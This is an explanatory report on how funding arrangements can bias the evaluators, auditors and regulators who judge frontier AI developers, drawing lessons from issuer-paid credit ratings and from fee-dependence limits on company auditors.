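# Funding caps and co-funding rules for bodies that oversee AI developers

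## Who pays for the oversight of AI developers, and how payment can bend a judgment

Several kinds of organisation judge the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which laws usually identify by the computing power used to train them. Governments and charities pay for some of this work, and the developers under review pay for some of it. An assessor (any person or body that judges a developer or its product) that depends on payments from the companies it judges has a reason to judge them leniently, a problem that accountants, credit rating agencies and drug regulators have known about for decades.

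Two kinds of rules are meant to contain the problem. A funding cap limits the share of an assessor's income that may come from one funder or from an industry as a whole. A co-funding rule requires industry money to be matched or pooled with money from another source. Whether either rule helps depends on how payment influences a judgment.

### The bodies that judge a frontier model

Evaluators test what a model can do and how safe it is. Apollo Research, for instance, mainly tests for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio mainly tests whether models can help with biological weapons. Auditors check whether a company's claims or practices meet a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company, from verification, which confirms a specific claim such as a figure for training compute. It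 notes that outsiders have done little verification so far, partly because developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify.

Standards bodies write the criteria that auditors apply, and do not need to examine models themselves. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Regulators enforce the law, and can demand information or impose fines where their statutes allow.

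Much of this work still depends on the developers' consent. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Two years later, developers still ran 68% of the evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced through their public model reports. But demand for outside evaluation is growing. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators, and an Illinois law, SB 315, calls for a yearly third-party audit. Six companies have also promised the White House to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors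 to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

### Ways of paying them

The arrangements differ in whose money it is and, more importantly, in who decides where it goes.

| Arrangement | Where the money comes from | Who decides which assessor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Client-pays | The company under review | That company |
| User fee | A company that applies for a regulator's review or holds its approvals | Nobody: the law names the regulator |
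| Levy | A compulsory charge on an industry | The law that sets up the overseer |
| Pooled fund | Several payers, into a common pot | A third party, which chooses and pays the assessors |
| Co-funding | Industry, plus another source in some required proportion | Varies: the rule fixes the mix, not the choice |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and individual donors | The donors |
| Taxes | The public | The legislature |
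| In-kind support | Goods or services, such as free model use, computing power or staff on loan | The giver |

The company under review pays under both client-pays and user-fee arrangements. But a company that dislikes its regulator cannot take its fee to another one, as it could with a reviewer it hired. It can lobby to change the law, which is slower and more visible than switching.

In-kind support is easy to miss because it may never appear in an assessor's accounts. An evaluator that refuses all cash from developers may still depend on them for free access to the models it evaluates. Philanthropic and government funding can also influence an assessor's judgment, since a donor may have strong views on AI or own shares in AI companies, and a government may want its own country's companies to win.

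According to Brundage and colleagues, AI assessment organisations currently get their money from a mix of philanthropy and developers' payments. They list several other possible payers, including insurers, who have a reason to want accurate assessments because they lose money when risks are underestimated. They don't recommend any funding model, because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

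### How money reaches a judgment

The influence begins with the choice of assessor, before any work is done. US law requires every publicly traded company to hire and pay an outside auditor. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point out that a client free to choose has many reasons to pick the firm most likely to approve its accounts. If honest firms differ in how strict they are and clients choose among them, the lenient firms will get more of the work, and codes of ethics don't prevent this. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for AI audits, partly to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

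An assessor can fear losing the job once it has been hired. Clients become more likely to switch auditors after a critical report, according to research that Moore and colleagues cite. An AI developer can also threaten to withhold its next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their conclusions to protect future access. A cap on fees does not reduce that pressure, because it affects even evaluators that charge nothing.

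Payment can also depend on the finding itself. The crudest form, a bonus for a pass, is easy to recognise and ban. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the minimum operating conditions proposed in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation organisations, cover contingent payment, along with model access and recusal. A fixed fee with the prospect of more business is harder to recognise and ban. One example from accounting is "low-balling", where the auditor offers a cheap first audit and expects to earn the money back through later fees or by selling the client something else. By 1999, services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue. Moore and colleagues cite studies on both sides of whether those sales biased the audits.

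Control of the agenda is harder to detect, because if a question is never asked, there is no finding to soften. Brundage and colleagues report that when outsiders work with confidential information, developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Most such assessments examine the model, and assessors seldom see how a company governs itself or uses AI internally. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Some of that gap probably has other causes, such as a shortage of people. They estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier safety evaluation at specialist nonprofits and government institutes.

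The hope of a later job can also bend an assessor's judgment, especially in a small field where developers are obvious future employers for anyone who has learned to test frontier models. In accounting, Moore and colleagues describe auditors at all levels moving to their clients, and staff rotating between the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen before both collapsed. A funding cap cannot limit this influence because the reward goes to an individual and is not part of the assessing body's income. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, which Brundage and colleagues would apply to moves in both directions.

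These channels exist, but how much damage they do is less certain. Moore and colleagues, severe critics of the auditing system, conceded in 2006 that there was only indirect evidence on whether hiring and firing decisions lowered audit quality.

### When a soft report pays

The fear of losing a client lends itself to a simple calculation. Suppose an assessor has found something bad, and can either report it plainly or write a soft report. Let V be the value of keeping the client, and p the added chance that an honest adverse report loses that client. Let d be the chance that somebody exposes a soft report, and L the assessor's loss if that happens. Honesty then costs pV on average and softness costs dL, so a soft report pays when

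pV > dL

In an invented example, the client is worth $10 million, and an honest report adds 0.4 to the chance of losing it. A soft report has a 0.05 chance of exposure, which would cost $50 million. The expected cost is $4 million for the honest report and $2.5 million for the soft one, so the soft report is cheaper. If the chance of exposure were 0.1, the soft report's expected cost would be $5 million, and the honest report would be cheaper. The two costs are equal when the chance of exposure is 0.08.

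A rule could change each of these terms. A long contract that the client cannot cancel lowers p. An inspector who repeats a sample of the work raises d. Fines and lawsuits raise L, but legislators can also lower it. A 1995 US law limited the damages an accounting firm owed in a securities fraud case to its proportionate share, where previously it could have owed the whole sum.

A funding cap works mainly by raising L rather than by lowering V. A $10 million client is worth $10 million whether the assessor earns $20 million a year or $200 million. To meet a cap, the assessor must either shrink the account or find more business elsewhere. The added business has the larger effect, because exposure would put it at risk.

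The idea goes back to *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) and a companion paper of the same year. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the reasoning. An auditor learns its way around a client's books, so later audits cost it less than the first. Competition forces it to bid low for the first year and recover the money afterwards, so an established client pays it more than the work costs. A client can use that surplus as leverage by threatening to leave. But an auditor with many clients earns a surplus on each and could lose them all if one deception came to light, so the other clients act as a "collateral bond" against cheating for any one of them.

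A little algebra shows what this implies for the level of a cap. Let s be one client's share of the assessor's business, and suppose that exposure would destroy all the rest of the business and cost nothing more. V is then proportional to s, and L to 1 − s. Softness pays when ps > d(1 − s), which rearranges to

s > d / (p + d)

In the invented example, the client accounts for $10 million out of $60 million, or about 17%. With a 0.05 chance of exposure, the highest safe share is about 11%, so the client's share is too high. With a 0.1 chance, the limit rises to 20% and the client's share falls within it. With no chance of exposure, no share above zero is safe. The right cap therefore depends on how likely exposure is. A cap of 15% could be too loose for an assessor whose work nobody checks and needlessly tight for one that faces regular inspection.

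Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) reached a related conclusion with a formal model of credit rating agencies, which had claimed that the need to protect their reputations kept them honest. In the model, this is true only if a large enough fraction of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. DeAngelo's condition concerns a single client, but this one concerns a whole line of business, and the difference matters for AI. The other business an assessor stands to lose works as a collateral bond only if those customers would leave on learning of a soft report. If they are all AI developers, some may prefer a soft assessor, and honesty towards one could drive away several others. A cap on income from the industry as a whole addresses this problem, which a cap per client leaves in place.

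Clients are also scarce. An assessor that served six developers and took no more than 10% of its income from each could get at most 60% of its income from them, and would have to find the rest elsewhere.

Simunic and Stein criticized the argument from other clients because nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve. Twenty years later, Moore and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether bigger audit firms resist pressure better and found it inconclusive. They also raised a perhaps more damaging objection, that individuals within a firm write its reports. A client may provide only 2% of the firm's income, but the partner in charge of the account may depend on it almost entirely for career success. Colleagues would bear much of the loss if a biased report were exposed.

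Timing gives an overseer another reason to favor the client. The client's anger at a harsh judgment is immediate and almost certain, while exposure of a lenient one is distant and may never come. Moore and colleagues note from the psychology of risk that people tend to gamble when they must choose between a sure loss now and the risk of a larger one later.

### Bias that needs no calculation

All of this assumes that the assessor knows the report is lenient, but much experimental work suggests that many assessors would not know.

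Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five hypothetical problems, chosen because the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in it. The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 4% of the time.

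That is a modest effect from a single firm, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations was in the same direction but not statistically significant. However, the experiment gave the auditors almost no incentive to be biased, since they had no real client to please and no fee at stake. They also had good reason to guard against bias, because all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its conviction and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

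A second experiment tried to separate the effect of money from that of loyalty. The researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictitious company and an agent to advise each of them. After advising their principals, the agents gave a private estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if it came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents still put the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, even though the bonus gave them a reason to drop their partisan view.

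The form of payment made no significant difference to these private estimates. Agents on a flat fee were biased, as were those who earned a share of the outcome or hoped for future business from their principal. With only 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay, so it does not show that contingent fees add no bias. It does suggest that a flat fee does not remove the bias. The agents also had little idea how biased they were. Buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee and some never met their principals, yet the two sides' private estimates still differed by more than $5 million.

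This kind of bias is hard to deter. A bigger fine does not frighten assessors who believe their report is fair, although it may prompt them to check it again. A cap on client funding also has little effect, because an assessor that gets 5% of its income from a client is still working for that client. In the experiment with professional auditors, the researchers varied who had hired them and found a difference even though no money was involved. That favours changing who hires the assessor over changing how much the client may pay.

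Small concessions can also build on one another, a process Moore and colleagues called "moral seduction" in their 2006 paper. In their hypothetical example, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year the auditor overlooks something slightly worse, because objecting would call the earlier decision into question. By the fourth year, auditor and client are hiding the record together.

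Some dispute that the bias is inescapable. In 1997 Bazerman and two other colleagues called objectivity "psychologically impossible" for auditors under the existing system. King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, tested that claim with 44 pairs of students who played managers and auditors. When managers could send friendly messages and build a false record of good behaviour, auditors trusted them too much, and the managers stole more. The excess trust disappeared when the auditors had first met as a group and knew that their peers would learn which of them had incurred the largest damages.

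King's auditors were students who were paid a flat fee and whom no client could dismiss, so the result is weak evidence about commercial pressure. It does weaken the case for the word "impossible". It is also closer to the critics' own position than it looks, because Moore and colleagues recommended that auditors answer to respected experts whose opinions they cannot easily guess. Arthur Andersen had an internal group of that sort, but senior management overruled it on Enron.

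Assessments of frontier AI leave plenty of room for this kind of bias. A score on a fixed test needs little interpretation, but deciding whether a developer's safeguards are adequate for the risk takes judgment, and the standards for that judgment are new. The accounting problems in the experiment had to be specially chosen for their ambiguity, whereas AI assessors face ambiguous problems routinely.

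### Five questions for any funding arrangement

The same questions can be put to a rating agency, a drug regulator or an AI evaluator.

1. **How much does industry pay?** This covers the share from the largest single payer (the assessor's fee dependence) as well as the industry's total, and it should count help in kind.
2. **Who chooses the assessor?** If the company under review does, it can select for leniency, and the assessor starts out on its side.
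3. **What does payment depend on?** A fee may be fixed in advance and still depend on the verdict, if the client decides afterwards whether to renew.
4. **Who checks the work?** Somebody has to be able to repeat or inspect it, or the chance of exposure is close to nil and a cap has nothing to work with.
5. **Who sees the result?** Private AI evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts that often restrict what they may disclose, according to Brundage and colleagues. If only the developer reads the full report, nobody else can tell a soft one from an honest one.

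## Credit ratings paid for by the companies being rated

The bond market is a good place to study what happens when companies pay the bodies that assess them, because rating agencies publish their ratings and borrowers later either repay or default. The two largest agencies also changed who paid them in the 1970s, so economists can compare ratings from before and after the change.

### How ratings work and who buys them

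A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower, called the issuer, is to repay it. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade bonds from AAA down to D, for default, and Moody's uses a very similar scale. Each step, such as from A− to A, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or above are "investment grade". Some pension funds and insurers can hold only these bonds, so an issuer whose rating falls below BBB− loses buyers and pays more interest.

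Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, which worked only as long as subscribers kept the ratings to themselves. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Today issuers pay, and anyone can see the main ratings for free. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the sum borrowed for most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500, so rating a $500 million bond could cost about $212,000.

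The issuer chooses the agency. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) quotes the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as saying that the issuer usually pays only if the agency issues the rating. Agencies sometimes receive a breakup fee for their analysis if it does not. An issuer can therefore approach several agencies and buy the best rating offered, a practice called rating shopping.

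Shopping for ratings inflates them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate a bond without bias, but with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one notch. If the issuer always buys the most favourable of the three ratings, the published rating will be about 0.85 notches too high on average.

Shopping for ratings is difficult with ordinary US corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P can work from the company's public accounts and rate nearly all of these bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Shopping is much easier with structured debt, meaning securities backed by a pool of mortgages or other loans and divided into "tranches" that absorb losses in a fixed order. An agency needs the issuer's own data to rate these securities, and an issuer that expects a poor rating can withhold the data.

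### Evidence that issuers get better ratings by paying

From 1970 to 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until July 1974, when S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. That rise was enough to lower the interest rate by about 10 basis points, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

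The comparison with Moody's rules out a general change in the economy or in rating standards as the cause. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, and an unrelated change at S&P in 1974 would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

More recent evidence comes from company loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls. Walt Disney took out a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further notch to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, used such differences to test whether agencies are less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost it more. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance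 of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a 26% reduction from the average.

Ratings shopping cannot easily explain this, because the comparison follows the same borrowers and loans after the agency has been chosen. The pattern also held after a collapse in commodity prices, which affected firms could hardly conceal, so it is unlikely to be explained by companies hiding bad news when a downgrade would be expensive. The agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade potentially profitable clients.

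This result weakens the case for funding caps. Moody's and S&P rate so many companies that a typical borrower can supply only a tiny share of their income, so a cap on income from each client would affect almost none of these relationships. The bias may come from the analysts and managers responsible for an account, as critics of auditing suspected, or from a general habit of keeping clients happy.

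In structured debt, a few banks bring agencies deal after deal. Efing and Hau studied 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, most of them European. Counting each agency that rated a deal separately gave them 1,404 cases. For each case, they converted the agency's ratings into the interest premium normally associated with them, and compared that premium with how much business the issuing bank gave the agency over the surrounding year. Because the same bank often gave one agency much more work than another, they could compare how different agencies treated the same bank, after controlling for late payments on the underlying loans and other signs of risk.

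Efing and Hau report that a one-standard-deviation increase in shared business, roughly a fourfold increase, was associated with a deal rating 41% better than average. The 41% is an approximation, and their logarithmic model implies an improvement of about a third. The average premium was only 10 basis points, so the improvement amounted to 3 or 4 basis points.

On average, Moody's rated 67% of a deal AAA. For the most important tenth of its clients, the average was 74%, even though borrowers in those clients' loan pools were more often behind on their payments. The US Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P cited a 2004 memorandum that gave client relationship managers a role in discussions of rating criteria.

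Part of the correlation may be reverse causation, since a bank that likes an agency's ratings will probably bring it more deals. That would be ratings shopping rather than favouritism, but both depend on the issuer's freedom to choose an agency.

### When reputation disciplines an agency

The agencies' main defence is that investors would ignore an unreliable rating, and issuers would then have no reason to buy it. A Moody's executive called the agency's track record "our bread and butter" in 1995. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of ratings from 1997 to 2002 which found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model on similar grounds. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with lower ratings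 defaulted more often over ten years.

This suggests that the agencies could rank securities of the same type. But investors and regulators also relied on a grade meaning the same thing across types, and it did not. Over 30 years of Moody's ratings, 27.2% of structured securities rated A defaulted, compared with 1.8% of corporate bonds and no government bonds, according to Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011). Structured debt was also Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. Poor models and a fall in house prices could have produced much of the gap in default rates without any bias, so the gap is weaker evidence about fees than the comparisons of the same bond or the same bank.

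A bad rating hurts an agency's reputation only if somebody notices it, and defaults are too rare to reveal it quickly. About 1% of the companies in Becker and Milbourn's sample defaulted within three years. Suppose an agency gives 100 bonds a grade that implies a 1% chance of default, but the true chance is 2%. If defaults are independent, there is still a 40% chance that no more than one bond defaults, and the agency's record will look as good as the grade implied. Many corporate bonds also last ten or twenty years, so the analyst who rated them may have left long before anyone can judge the rating.

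Inflated ratings are even less likely to be exposed when deals are complex. Efing and Hau found that agencies' favours to important clients were larger in deals with many tranches, which outsiders find harder to check. The favours were also more than twice as strong in the boom of 2004 to 2006, when few loans were failing and fees were high. There were so few large issuers that losing one would have badly hurt an agency. Mathis and colleagues' condition for honesty, that enough income must come from outside complex products, was hardest to meet when those products became the agencies' main source of revenue.

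Reputation also fails if the people who recognize that a rating is unreliable can pass the loss to others. Herpfer and Maturana found that banks charged more interest on loans where a downgrade would be costly, which suggests that the banks knew those ratings were less reliable. The banks were also more likely to sell those loans, and the funds that bought them demanded much less extra interest for the risk.

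Competition among rating agencies does not necessarily help. Becker and Milbourn studied Fitch's growth from 1995 to 2006, when it became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued under a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Moody's and S&P's ratings rose in industries where Fitch's share grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after stricter controls.

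The ratings also became less informative. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition reduces the profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, so it has less reason to protect that reputation.

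The evidence for causation is weaker than the evidence for correlation. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined this problem. Becker and Milbourn tried to address it by predicting Fitch's later growth from its position in 1995, but this method cannot rule out every difference between industries.

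### When investors pay

Some smaller agencies still charge investors. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…?*, Xia (2014) examined how S&P responded when one of these agencies, Egan-Jones, began covering companies that S&P already rated. The sample contained 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011, according to a CFA Institute digest (2014). After Egan-Jones started covering a company, S&P's ratings of it became about three times as responsive to changes in its credit risk.

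S&P might have improved for other reasons, such as the scandals and reforms of those years. But it seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating, as one would expect if it feared looking lenient. The quality of ratings fell as Fitch grew and rose as Egan-Jones grew, so who pays the new competitor may matter more than how many competitors there are.

Comparisons of the two payment models give mixed results. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's ratings were more stable, but they were slower to identify the risk of default and ranked companies by risk less accurately. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient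 than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. An agency's skill and methods evidently also affect its ratings, and comparisons of a few firms cannot separate these effects from the effect of payment.

Investors also have a stake in ratings. Those who already hold a bond may not want it downgraded, and those who face limits on risky holdings may want a good rating on a bond that pays high interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would help such investors get around their capital requirements. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the SEC raised this possible conflict when it sanctioned Egan-Jones in January 2013 for misstatements in its registration application.

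Investor-paid ratings also still face the older problem of free-riding. A rating is useful to everyone who hears it, but each investor would rather someone else bought it. In Cole and Cooley's formal model (*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, 2023), having investors pay is efficient if this problem can be overcome, but otherwise produces too little information. If agencies keep their findings private to prevent free-riding, several may do the same research. Bongaerts argues in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (2019) that this duplication can make investor-paid ratings wasteful.

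### A board to choose the agency

In 2010 the US Congress considered leaving the fees with issuers and taking away their choice of agency. An amendment by Senator Al Franken, which the Senate passed that May, would have had the SEC set up a board to assign an agency to each new structured security, possibly at random. An agency could then give a harsh rating without losing the next deal, and the issuer could not shop for its initial rating. (Researchers have tested random assignment in an experiment with pollution auditors in India.)

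The final law, section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, was less definite. It favoured assigned ratings but gave the SEC ample room to avoid them. The SEC had two years to study the idea, as its *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) explains. It then had to create a system that stopped issuers from choosing their rating agency, but only as it judged "necessary or appropriate". It had to use the Senate's design unless it decided an alternative would better serve the public and investors.

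In their December 2012 report, according to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's staff weighed an assignment system against other methods of payment and against changes to Rule 17g-5, which encourages rival agencies to publish ratings that the issuer has not requested. They recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. Joffe (2013), a former Moody's Analytics director who took part, concluded in *Mr. Ratings Reformer Goes to Washington* that the Franken amendment "is dead". The SEC has never adopted the assignment system.

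Some of the difficulties were practical. Eight agencies were registered to rate structured debt in 2011, and the largest three had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings. A board could have sent most deals to those three, which would have preserved their dominance, or to agencies with much less experience. It would also have needed a way to reward accuracy, since guaranteed work reduces an agency's incentive to rate well as well as its incentive to be lenient. In its *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda*, the SEC asked whether awarding work based on measures of accuracy would distort the ratings, and what conflicts of interest the board itself might have.

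Most participants in the securitization market also opposed the plan, although some investors and rating services supported it, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The Structured Finance Association (2021), a trade group, still argued years later that assigning raters would replace one conflict of interest with another, lower the quality of service and let a quasi-government board influence companies' borrowing costs.

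These objections come from an interested party. A board might face political pressure, but it would not lose revenue when an agency gave a harsh rating. The risk to quality is more serious, because defaults are slow to appear and a board would find it hard to know which agencies deserved more work.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Issuer-pays is still the dominant model. The Congressional Research Service (2024) counted ten agencies registered with the SEC in March 2024, of which S&P, Moody's and Fitch earned 91% of the revenue. The assignment provision, *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*, was still in the U.S. Code in May 2026.

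The SEC has overseen credit rating agencies since a 2006 law gave it power to examine those that register with it. Its Rule 17g-5 also sets a funding cap by barring a registered agency from rating a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. This cap restricts a new agency with a few clients much more than it restricts Moody's or S&P.

Penalties have not obviously worked either. S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over ratings they issued before the financial crisis, and promised to protect ratings from business concerns. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies then became more willing to impose costly downgrades, and the bias in their sample was largely stable from 2001 to 2016.

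India's regulator made rating agencies disclose what issuers paid them, including fees for services such as risk consulting. Baghai and Becker (2018) used the data in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* to compare agencies' ratings of the same companies. On average, an agency rated an issuer about 0.3 notches higher if the issuer also bought consulting from it. Disclosure let outsiders measure this favouritism, which existing US figures on total revenue would not reveal.

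*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, from Stories.Finance, makes the proposal closest to a co-funding rule, which is to require agencies to balance issuers' fees with revenue from investors. An agency would then have paying customers who could leave if its ratings became too generous. Xia's results are somewhat encouraging, but they concern pressure from a separate, investor-paid agency. A single agency with both kinds of client could still favour whichever was more profitable. Agencies would also have to sell investors something they cannot get free, such as detailed research or data, because the ratings themselves are public.

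## Company auditors: limits on fee dependence and a levy for their overseer

An audit of a company's accounts ends with a published opinion on whether they give a fair picture of its finances. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, as a bond issuer does with a rating agency. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have kept this arrangement but regulate how much an auditor may depend on one client, what else it may sell that client, and how long the two may work together.

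Regulators and standard-setters acknowledge that it is a problem for companies to choose and pay their own auditors. The EU's 2014 audit regulation refers to the conflict of interest in a system "whereby the auditee selects and pays the auditor". The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that accountancy bodies in many countries adopt. Under IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), any fee that a client negotiates and pays creates a "self-interest threat", and the auditor must judge whether the threat is acceptable.

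### Enron and the US rules

Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion a year, so no plausible cap on fee dependence would have applied. But Enron mattered much more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner in charge of the audit. In February 2001, when Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, they thought its fees could reach $100 million a year.

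A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its other clients. In DeAngelo's theory, the fear of such a loss keeps a large auditor honest, but it did not keep the Houston partners honest, perhaps because they thought exposure unlikely or did not see their own leniency.

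The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002, after a second huge accounting fraud, this one at the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act, available from GovInfo, does not limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client. Instead, it restricts particular services and relationships.

**Banned services.** An auditor may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, outsourced internal audit, management or human resources services, investment banking, or legal and expert services unrelated to the audit. Most of these would require the auditor to check its own work or act for the client. Tax advice and other services are allowed if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The committee may approve services late if they come to no more than 5% of what the company paid its auditor that year and the company did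 not at first recognise them as non-audit work.

**Control by the audit committee.** This committee of directors, rather than the company's managers, must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. Its members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The company must provide whatever funding the committee thinks appropriate for the audit.

**Rotation and cooling off.** The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave an audit after five years, but their firm can stay indefinitely. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

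The audit committee is the most ambitious of these changes because it alters who within the company chooses the auditor. Managers still have some influence, however. Beck and Mauldin (2014), in *Who's Really in Charge?*, studied audit fees during the financial crisis and found larger cuts at companies with powerful finance chiefs and smaller cuts at companies with more powerful audit committees.

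### What happens above 15%

The EU regulation and the international code limit fee dependence, mainly for "public-interest entities", which include listed companies, banks and insurers. Both set the threshold at 15% of the audit firm's total fees, counting everything the client pays, not just the audit fee. They differ in what happens when a client's fees exceed the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | First consequence | If the dependence continues |
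|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, public-interest clients | Over 15% in each of three consecutive years | The auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. The committee must consider having another auditor review the work before the report comes out. | The committee decides whether the auditor may stay, for two more years at most. |
| International code, public-interest clients | Over 15% in each of two consecutive years | The firm must determine whether a review by an outside accountant, before it issues the second year's opinion, could make the threat acceptable. If so, it must arrange one. | The firm must leave after the fifth year's opinion, with an exception for the public interest. |
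| International code, other clients | Over 30% in each of five consecutive years | The firm must consider an outside review of the fifth year's work, before or after the opinion, and arrange it if it would help. | The firm repeats this every year and need not leave. |

Both 15% rules allow an auditor to earn more than 15% of its fees from one client, but doing so starts a process that may end the relationship about five years later. A client that supplied 60% of a firm's fees would set off the same steps as one that supplied 16%. By contrast, the SEC's 10% rule for rating agencies bars an agency from rating a client that reaches that threshold.

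Suppose a small audit firm earns €40 million a year, of which one listed company pays €6.4 million, or 16%. Under the international code, the firm must consider an outside review before it signs the second year's opinion. Under the EU regulation, it must go to the client's audit committee after the third year. If nothing changes, the firm must give up the audit after about five years under either rule. But if it wins €3 million of other business in the third year and the client's fee stays the same, the client's share falls to 14.9% and the count starts again.

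The EU rule also leaves the main decisions to a committee of the client's own directors. An independent committee may treat the auditor's dependence as a risk to shareholders, but it may also like its current auditor. The regulator can at least see the dependence, because auditors must send it a yearly list of their public-interest clients and the revenue from each. The international code goes further by requiring public disclosure. If a client has supplied over 15% of the firm's fees for two years running and does not disclose this, the firm must do so itself.

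Under the code's exception, a regulator or professional body must agree that keeping the auditor is in the public interest. An outside accountant must then review each year's work before the auditor issues its opinion. One possible reason for an exception is that no other firm can do the audit. That excuse would be common in frontier AI, which has few assessors and few clients.

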